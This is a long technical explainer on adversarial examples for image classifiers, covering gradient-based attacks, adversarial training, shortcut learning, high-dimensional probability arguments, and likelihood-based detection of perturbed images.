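# Adversarial Examples, Shortcut Learning and the Distribution of Natural Images

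## What are adversarial examples, and what is shortcut learning?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though its true label hasn't changed. The best-studied inputs are photographs. People usually can't see any difference between the original and the altered copy, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly puts the copy in another class, often with high confidence. Shortcut learning is a broader idea. It happens when a classifier learns to rely on patterns that predict the label in ordinary data but are not what people meant it to learn. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on works well on ordinary photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach.

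Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples are an instance of shortcut learning, and much of the disagreement is about which images training constrains a model's output on.

### Images, classifiers and standard training

To a computer, a colour photograph is a list of numbers. The usual input to an image classifier has 224 rows and 224 columns of pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue, so the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so neighbouring levels differ by 1/255. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Altering the photograph moves the point, and the distance it moves measures the size of the alteration.

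ImageNet is the usual testing ground. For its classification task, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people give each one a single label out of 1000 categories, such as golden retriever or container ship. A typical classifier for the task is ResNet, a neural network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, fitted to 1.28 million of these images and checked on 50,000 others. The network computes 1000 scores, z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, and a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities:

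pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Every point in the space gets an output, including the vast majority, which look like television static. So the classifier divides the entire space into regions, one per class, and the surface where the output changes is a decision boundary.

Standard training sets the network's internal weights, written θ. For an image x with label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y is near zero when the right label gets a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. He and colleagues took 256 images at a time and computed the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. They moved every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeated this up to 600,000 times, or about 120 passes through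 the training images.

The procedure is meant to achieve a low average loss over the natural distribution, which is the distribution of images and labels that the real process generates without an attacker. This average weights each image by how often it occurs, so an image that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing, however badly the classifier handles it. Classifiers do very well by the same kind of average. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 91.0 per cent accuracy for the best standard ImageNet classifier on the public leaderboards.

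### The definition, and the discovery of 2013

Take an image x that a classifier f labels correctly, so that f(x) = y. Add a perturbation δ, which is a list of 150,528 small changes. The sum x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and if the true label of x + δ is still y. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring size, and ε is the perturbation budget. Two norms cover most of the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On ImageNet the customary L∞ budget is 4/255, so each value may move by up to four of its 255 steps. A perturbation that uses that budget in full on every coordinate has an L2 length of about 6.1. For comparison, the distance from a black image to a uniform mid-grey one is about 194.

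No formula can check the condition about the true label, so researchers rely on ε being so small that a person would never change their mind about the picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a second reason to expect the classifier's answer to stay the same. An 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a change smaller than that should not affect the output of any sensible decision rule.

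People had been evading spam filters with carefully chosen words since at least 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to similar attacks on image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the shortest r (in the L2 norm) such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly when f is a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser, and succeeded on every image they tried. They showed randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time, had labelled correctly, next to near-identical copies that it labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 per value, which is less than two steps on the 0–255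 pixel scale.

### Finding a perturbation by following the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues soon showed that a much cruder search is enough to find adversarial examples. It uses the same calculus as training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed image.

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list that gives for each of the 150,528 values how fast the loss rises as that value increases. For a small perturbation,

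L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ takes its full allowance with the same sign as gᵢ. That gives the one-step formula, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

By the approximation above, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. Each term is tiny, but there are 150,528 of them and they all increase the loss. With ε = 0.007, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, which still leaves the digits readable because the images are nearly pure black and white. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered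 test digits.

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, because the gradient itself changes along the way. The remedy is to take several shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this repeated version, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard tool:

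xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )

Here α is the step size, gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ, and Π is the projection. Under an L∞ budget, the projection takes any pixel value that differs from the original photograph's by more than ε and moves it back to the limit.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. To test how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well, though not perfectly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik,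 Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy is 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack, a now-standard set of four attacks, than under 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, is therefore best read as an upper limit on a model's true robustness.

### Random noise of the same size

Adversarial examples are surprising because classifiers can tolerate random noise of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST. One small network misclassified 2.0 per cent of unaltered test digits, 2.2 per cent with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.06, and all of them with adversarial perturbations averaging 0.062. In another trial they added noise so heavy (standard deviation 1) that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51 per cent right.

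The arithmetic in the last section explains the gap. Suppose each δᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal probability, chosen independently. The terms gᵢδᵢ then mostly cancel, and the size of their sum is typically about ε times the L2 length of g. The attacker's sum is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. If those entries are all of similar size, the attacker's sum is larger by a factor of about √n, which is 388 for 150,528 coordinates.

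Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this for real classifiers, provided the decision boundary near the image is not too curved. To change the classification, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one, where d is the number of dimensions. They put this factor at roughly 400 for ImageNet. In their illustration, an invisible adversarial perturbation makes a network mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke, while random noise must be plainly visible to cause the same mistake. They also showed that an attacker restricted to a randomly chosen subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length.

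*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the result to other norms, including L∞, and the extended result predicts the behaviour of VGG-19, a widely used ImageNet network, quite accurately. The same analysis explains why crude compression does so little harm to classification. Most of the photographs tested kept their label even when their encoding was reduced to about 3 bits, which is a far more visible change than any adversarial one.

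A point very close to the photograph gets the wrong label, but a random step of the same length from the photograph almost never lands on such a point.

### Transfer and adversarial training

Adversarial perturbations made for one network can also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues tested for this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves, training a separate network on each, and trying perturbations made for the first network on the second. At their minimal size, the perturbations raised the second network's error only to 5.9 per cent, from 2.1 per cent on clean digits. When enlarged to an average of 0.1, they raised it to 43 per cent, while random noise of that size gave 2.7 per cent. Transfer is partial and depends on the perturbation's size, but two networks that shared no training images should not show it at all if their weak spots were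 pure accidents of training.

The natural defence is to include the attack in the training. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed one-step adversarial examples into the training of an MNIST network and cut its error on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its general form, now known as adversarial training. Where standard training seeks weights with a low average loss on the images themselves, adversarial training seeks

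the minimum over θ of the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, training approximates the inner maximum with PGD. For each batch of images, it finds the most damaging perturbations it can within the budget, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way in 2017, and found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attack than to classify clean images.

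Almost a decade of work has improved the figures, but classifiers are still less accurate under attack than on clean images. Reznik and colleagues examined four strong ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The classifiers labelled 71.0 to 79.7 per cent of clean images correctly, and 42.2 to 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack. Across 30 such ImageNet models, Bunzel found a mean robust accuracy of 46.7 per cent. These models were also less accurate on clean images, scoring on average 8.5 points below standard classifiers of the same architecture.

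### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to give one explanation for many separate failures of neural networks. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions.

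"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines shortcuts by sorting all possible decision rules, or ways of assigning labels to images, into four nested groups. Its toy example is the problem of telling pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

The outermost group contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The rule "answer star whenever there is a white pixel" belongs only to this group, because both shapes contain white pixels. A smaller group inside it contains the rules that label the training set correctly. Some of these work only by memorising the training pictures, so they fail on new ones.

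The next group contains rules that also pass an i.i.d. test, which uses new images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. Researchers usually create this test by splitting one collection at random. For stars and moons, at least three rules pass. One uses shape, one uses location, and one uses the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish between these rules, however many images it contains.

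The innermost group is the intended solution, which here is the rule that uses shape. It also works on out-of-distribution images, which come from a different distribution than the training images. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails out-of-distribution tests that the intended rule would pass.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network on the toy problem. It did very well on the i.i.d. test but no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear in any corner, so it had learned to classify by location. That rule fit all the training pictures, and only the intentions of the people who drew them made it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is the intended one lies "in the eye of the beholder". The network's design also matters. They note that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have taken this shortcut.

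They write that adversarial examples "can at least partly be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning". Their reason is that the tiny changes alter highly predictive patterns that networks use to classify objects but people cannot see (researchers call these non-robust features). They also describe adversarial attacks as tests on "model-specific worst-case" out-of-distribution data, and they take a successful attack as a sign that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring".

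A standard ImageNet classifier passes its i.i.d. test but fails on altered photographs that the intended rule would label correctly. If those photographs count as out-of-distribution, the classifier's rule is a shortcut by definition, but calling it one doesn't explain the error. A stronger and more interesting claim is that a real predictive pattern causes the error, as location did for the stars and moons. In that case, the experimenters could name the cue and vary it alone. An adversarial perturbation can shift all 150,528 values at once, in a direction computed from the classifier's own gradient, and nobody can tell just by inspecting it which pattern the classifier was using, or whether there was one.

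Two questions remain: whether such small changes reveal shortcut learning in that stronger sense, and why the altered images have almost no chance of arising naturally. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they were this improbable when they wondered how a network could do so well on test images and so badly on nearly identical ones. The two questions need separate answers, because an image's improbability doesn't by itself explain why a classifier gets it wrong. A photograph with one exact pattern of random sensor noise is also extremely improbable, yet classifiers label such photographs correctly almost every time.

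## What does it mean to say that an image has near-zero probability?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial inputs have "extremely low probability", so a test set almost never contains one. They also suggested that these inputs are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies close to virtually every test image. They offered this only as a possible explanation and admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs appear.

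### The comparison with rational numbers

The rational numbers are the fractions, such as 3/7. They are dense, meaning that every stretch of the number line, however short, contains some. But they take up no length in total, so a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a toy classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It labels every irrational number correctly and every fraction incorrectly. On randomly drawn test numbers it is always right, but there are misclassified fractions arbitrarily close to every test number.

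So the two halves of the guess are compatible. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why training should produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had only pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks. Tanay and Griffin propose instead that an ordinary boundary runs close to the data, which does not require scattered pockets of error.

Taken literally, the comparison with the rational numbers also fails mathematically. A network's scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong class has the strictly highest score at some altered image, it also has the highest score throughout a small enough ball around that image. A ball has positive volume, whereas the rational numbers don't fill any interval. The errors of a real network can therefore be extremely improbable under noise, but the set of them can't have zero size, as the set of rational numbers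 does.

There is also direct evidence against fine pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved images along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and found that the wrong answers filled continuous stretches of the line. They added that transfer would be surprising if errors sat only at very precise locations. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the errors shared by two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, span 25 independent directions. The difference matters in practice. According to *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), isolated points or very thin pockets would be much less worrying than large, compact regions.

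A looser version of the guess still holds. The errors that an attacker exploits lie in a region of tiny probability, and nearly every photograph is within ε of that region. The region can have tiny probability even if its volume is large, as the worked example below shows.

### Four different claims

"Near-zero probability" can describe the probability of a single image, the density at a point, the support of the distribution, or the mass of a region. People easily confuse these meanings, which have very different consequences.

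Every individual image is improbable, including those that a classifier labels correctly. If an image has 150,528 values and each can take 256 levels, there are about 10^362,507 possible images. If a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of two levels to each value, any particular noisy copy of a scene has a probability of roughly 10^-138,000.

Density is probability per unit of volume. The probability of a region is the density added up over the whole region, so a region with low density can still have substantial probability if its volume is huge. Density also depends on how the image is encoded. Storing brightness on a different curve can reverse which of two images has the higher density, but it doesn't change the probability of any set of images.

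The support of the image distribution is, roughly, the set of images that can occur at all. If natural images lay exactly on a thin manifold, almost any perturbation would move an image off the support, but so would almost any random noise, which classifiers mostly tolerate. If the camera adds even slight Gaussian noise, the support is the entire space, so no image lies off it. Whether an adversarial example is off the support may therefore depend on a modelling detail that makes no visible difference to the images.

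Test accuracy depends on probability mass. Let E be the set of all images that the classifier mislabels, and P(E) the probability that a natural image falls in E. P(E) is the classifier's error rate, which an i.i.d. test estimates. For the best standard ImageNet classifier it is about 9 per cent, which is far from negligible, so the guess of near-zero probability can apply only to part of E. That part consists of the mislabelled images that an attacker can reach but that almost never occur among ordinary photographs. If it had a mass of 1 per cent, a test on 50,000 images would include about 500 of them. If the test includes none, we can be 95 per cent confident that the mass is below about 6 in 100,000. The test can't distinguish a mass of one in a million from one of 10^-1000, nor can standard training, and the difference doesn't matter for the accuracy figure.

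P(E) can be small even when a large share of photographs lie close to E. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) calls this share the "vulnerable mass" and defines it as the probability, measured on the image manifold, that a data point lies within a given budget of the decision boundary. The attacked image may lie off the manifold. Huang also distinguishes between whether a route across the boundary exists and whether a particular procedure can find it. An attack can miss routes that exist, so if it fails on half of the photographs, its success rate gives only a lower limit on the vulnerable mass.

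Huang derives a law for how vulnerable mass grows. When the budget rises from δ to δ + t, with t small, each uniform piece of the data contributes new mass in proportion to t^γ, up to constant factors, where

γ = (m − d) / β.

Here m is the dimension of the manifold, d is the number of directions along it in which the distance to the boundary stays level, and β describes how steeply that distance rises in the remaining directions. In the ordinary case d = m − 1 and β = 1, so doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable mass. If the newly vulnerable images start from a single point of a 20-dimensional manifold (d = 0, β = 1), doubling t multiplies that mass by about a million. A model can therefore look safe at one budget and deteriorate quickly just above it. The law depends on assumptions about how smoothly the distance to the boundary varies, and Huang presents the theory as structural. It provides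 definitions and growth rates, but researchers must still estimate the vulnerable mass of an actual network.

### A worked example with Gaussian noise

Nobody can write down the natural distribution of photographs, but noise around a single photograph is easy to analyse. Take an ImageNet photograph and add independent Gaussian noise to each of its n = 150,528 values, with standard deviation σ = 2/255. Ignore the limits at pure black and pure white. The density at a noisy copy x + δ is

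(2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖δ‖² / 2σ²),

which depends on δ only through its L2 length. In this many dimensions the length hardly varies. Almost every draw has a length between 3.02 and 3.07, close to σ√n = 3.04.

An adversarial perturbation can move every value by exactly 2/255, up or down according to the sign of the classifier's gradient. This perturbation is also 3.04 long, so the altered image has the same density as a typical noisy copy and would not stand out by density alone. The unaltered photograph has the highest density, about 10^32,687 times that of the altered image, yet in practice no draw of the noise lands near it.

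The difference between the sign pattern and the noise is in their direction. Let u be the direction of the sign pattern, scaled to length one. The noise's component along u is the sum of the products δᵢuᵢ, and it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The sign pattern's own component along u is its full length, 3.04, which is 388σ. For large k, a Gaussian variable lies more than k standard deviations above its mean with probability

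exp(−k²/2) / (k√(2π)).

At k = 388 this probability is about 10^-32,690. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to u, and 388σ from the photograph. The classifier then gives the wrong answer on everything beyond the boundary, which is half of the space, but in practice the noise never reaches it. If the boundary is ten times closer, at a distance of 0.304, the probability is still about 10^-329.

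These probabilities apply to one kind of noise around one photograph. Natural images also vary in lighting, pose and focus, which change many pixels together, and some of these changes may move an image much further along u than independent noise does. The figure of 10^-32,690 is therefore not the probability of encountering such an image in the world.

Curvature in the boundary can greatly raise or lower the fraction of noisy copies that are misclassified. Suppose the region where the classifier gives the right label is a ball of radius 15, and the photograph sits 0.304 inside its surface. Noise of length 3.04 goes almost entirely sideways, and over that distance the surface bends inwards by about 0.31, slightly more than the gap. More than four-fifths of the noisy copies then end up outside the ball, compared with a fraction of 10^-329 for a flat boundary at the same distance. This requires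 the surface to bend towards the photograph in a large share of all directions. If it bends in only a handful, the noise has too small a component in those directions to matter. If the wrong region is a narrow spike pointing at the photograph, the noise enters it even more rarely than it would cross a flat boundary.

### From errors in noise to a nearby boundary

The same calculation also runs backwards. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the share μ of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong and worked out how far away a flat boundary must be:

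distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it does determine how long the noise is. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions that noise is about 0.17 long. In the 3072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is about 5.54 long, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

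For the ImageNet example above, with σ = 2/255 and noise of length 3.04, a flat boundary gives the following distances:

| Share of noisy copies mislabelled | Distance to the boundary | How many times shorter than the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.018 | 167 |
| 1 in 2000 | 0.026 | 118 |
| 1 in a million | 0.037 | 82 |
| 10^-329 | 0.304 | 10 |
| 10^-32,690 | 3.04 | 1 |

If a classifier mislabels even a tiny fraction of the noisy copies of a photograph, its decision boundary must be very close to the photograph. Moving the boundary as far away as a tenth of the noise's length would require an error rate too small for any experiment to measure.

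Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1 per cent error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. Their MNIST example was a clear exception, because adversarial training had made that network robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise.

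One of their ImageNet photographs, of a panda, shows how roughly the formula can fit. The network labelled 0.1 per cent of the photograph's noisy copies (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, about 38 per cent of the noisy copies would fall on its far side. Unless the network labelled that many of them "indri", the boundary must curve away from the photograph.

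Ford and colleagues also give a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies (with μ below one half), then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No arrangement of the errors puts them farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat boundary does. The bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph at the centre. The distances the researchers measured for five networks were already close to this limit.

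Adversarial examples of this sort lie well inside the support of the noisy distribution, because Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere. With μ at 1 per cent, one in a hundred random draws lands in the error region. The guess about extremely low probability is therefore wrong for these noisy images. How far this applies to ordinary photographs depends on the noise level. In the panda example, σ was about 20 steps on the pixel scale, which produces heavier grain than most ImageNet photographs have.

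Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, describe classifiers whose answers random noise almost never changes, although a small change that does so exists. They call such a classifier probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable. They found adversarial perturbations for 94.2 per cent of the images they tried on ResNet-50 and 97.1 per cent on VGG-19. For each of these images they then drew 2000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. At least one of the 2000 caused an error for only 2.5 per cent of the images on ResNet-50 and 1.4 per cent on VGG-19.

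This doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues. As the table shows, a clean record over 2000 noisy copies tells us only that a flat boundary is probably no closer than about a hundredth of the noise's length. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance d and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius r, the chance of crossing is at most

½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

With r = 10d and ImageNet's dimensions, this is again about 10^-329, so even 2.5 per cent is far more than flat boundaries would produce. Around those few images, either the boundary curves towards the photograph or the attack missed an error roughly ten times closer than the one it found.

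The analysis also covers curved boundaries of limited steepness, but the effect disappears when two classes fill half-balls that touch along their flat faces. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a half-ball lie very close to its flat face, so the rate at which random noise changes labels doesn't shrink to zero as the dimension grows. With a fixed gap between the classes, however small, the rate does fall to zero. The gap therefore protects a classifier from random noise, but it also prevents tests with random noise from revealing the classifier's weakness.

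### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

These results rely on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies in or near any set that contains half of it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, for example, more than 99.9 per cent of the surface is either in a given hemisphere or within 0.01 of it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem in which the two classes are concentric spheres, so the experimenters knew exactly where the data lay. It proves a bound that relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a data point to the nearest error.

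Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem for images with values between 0 and 1, which form a cube in n dimensions. They assume that the images of class c have a density that never exceeds some number U, where an even spread over the whole cube would have density 1. They also assume that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and gives label c to at most half of the cube's volume. A random image from class c is then either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

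1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The original statement of the theorem has a slip in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from its proof.)

Points with a label other than c take up at least half of the cube. By concentration of measure, the set of all points within ε of them covers all but exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume. Only points in the remaining region are safe from attack, and the probability that an image from class c falls there is at most U times the region's volume.

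If two classes are each spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and at ε = 1 the theorem implies that at least 98.6 per cent of each class is vulnerable. This holds for any classifier, however it was trained. In ImageNet's dimensions, a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each value by about two-thirds of one pixel step. Because each class is spread evenly over its half, the altered images are also no less probable than the originals, so adversarial examples in this setting would have nothing to do with leaving the distribution.

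However, Shafahi and colleagues count an altered image as adversarial if the classifier's label for it differs from the original's class, even if its true class has changed too. If the classifier is perfect, the altered image belongs to the other class. The theorem then shows that the classes themselves lie close together, which isn't true of photographs of pandas and poodles.

The assumption about U also fits photographs badly. Images spread evenly over the cube look like static, and real classes occupy a minute part of it. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal and colleagues (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class keeps nearly all of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. The safely classified points are those left after removing a layer of thickness ε from the region with their label, and in high dimensions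 that layer contains almost all of the volume. A ball in 150,528 dimensions that loses 1 per cent of its radius keeps about 10^-657 of its volume. Concentration in a tiny volume therefore makes robustness possible in principle, but the classes must also be far enough apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured these volumes for images of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes by fitting a box around each class, lined up with the directions in which the images vary most. Each box had volume e^(−λn), and for the seeds the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. If a class fits in such a box, U is at least e^(λn). At λ = 0.80, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues is then non-trivial only for perturbations that change a typical value by about half of the range from black to white. The boxes may be too thin, because the seed data had only 300 original photographs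 per class, plus flipped, cropped and compressed copies. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the guarantee to cover the perturbations that succeed in practice.

Shafahi and colleagues were cautious about applying their results. The simple form of their bound is very weak for L∞ budgets and guarantees nothing at ε = 4/255, even when the data are spread perfectly evenly. They also argued that high dimension alone doesn't make classifiers vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of every MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block exactly doubles both the L2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier and the L2 length of the image. CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as these enlarged digits, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of the images, and called the question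 of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which estimated concentration from samples of real datasets, also concluded that it can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

Existing classifiers become easier to attack at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at several sizes and recorded the mean squared change needed for 90 per cent of attacks to succeed. For one adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed fell about thirtyfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The perturbation's L2 length barely changed, from about 2.9 to 3.2, whereas enlarging the perturbation along with the picture would have increased it about sixfold. The theorems don't explain this, because their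 assumptions fail for these images, and the researchers don't settle whether the cause is the data or the networks' architecture.

### Which process counts as natural?

All of these probabilities depend on the process that produces the images. ImageNet's photographs came from online searches, so a photograph that nobody had put online could not be included. The distribution of all photographs people take is much wider, with many more dark, blurred and accidental shots. An image that is practically impossible under ImageNet's collection process can therefore be ordinary in this wider distribution.

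Small technical steps, such as file compression, also matter. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network, trained with Gaussian noise, on severely noisy photographs. It was 57 per cent accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10 per cent accurate on the published versions of the noisy images, which were JPEG files. The compression is hard to see, and no attacker was involved. Whether the misclassified images count as improbable depends on whether saving a noisy picture as a JPEG is part of the natural process, and outside the laboratory it often is.

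The natural distribution, as defined here, leaves out attackers, but a deployed classifier may well face them. If an attacker supplies one upload in a hundred, the classifier will receive adversarial images at that rate, however improbable they were under the process that produced its training set.

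## Do adversarial images measurably leave the natural distribution?

Adversarial images mostly do leave the natural distribution measurably. On small images, ordinary attacks produce pictures that have a far lower likelihood than real ones under a statistical model of the training data. They also move pictures away from the image manifold, as far as anyone can locate it. But random noise does both too, and classifiers usually tolerate it. The measurements are therefore much better evidence that adversarial examples are improbable than that their improbability causes the error. Attackers can also cause some errors with images that stay within the distribution.

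### Likelihood under a model of the training images

A neural network can learn an approximation to the density of natural images. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, which goes through the values of an image row by row and predicts each one from those before it. The product of these predictions is the likelihood of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

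They trained the PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, each with n = 3072 values. Because p(x) is extremely small, they reported −log₂ p(x) / n, the number of bits per value. This is roughly the space each value would take up in a file compressed with the model, so a higher figure means a less likely image. Unaltered test images averaged 3.0 bits per value.

Song and colleagues added a cause to an earlier guess by Szegedy and colleagues. They hypothesized that adversarial examples lie where the training distribution has low density, and that classifiers get them wrong because the training data include hardly any images from that region. They compared this to training a network on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers. The hypothesis would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, since classifiers trained on the same images have little training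 data from the same regions.

To test a single image x′, they counted how many of the N training images had a likelihood no higher than that of x′. If the count is T, the p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

If x′ comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. An image less likely than any of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gets p = 0.00002. The p-values of unaltered test images were spread almost evenly.

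Song and colleagues then perturbed the test images to fool a ResNet, without giving the PixelCNN any information about the network or the attacks. The basic iterative method in the table below is a form of PGD. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Budgets are in steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Perturbation | ResNet accuracy, budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | p-values at budget 8 |
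|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% | almost even |
| Random noise | 92% | 87% | 76% | far from even |
| Fast gradient sign method | 33% | 15% | 11% | far from even |
| Basic iterative method | 10% | 0% | 0% | far from even |
| DeepFool | 12% | 6% | 6% | uneven, but less so |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7% | 0% | 0% | uneven, but less so |

Every attack lowered the images' likelihood, as the hypothesis predicts, but the size of the drop didn't match the loss of accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, yet it was harder to detect than random noise, which lowered accuracy by five points.

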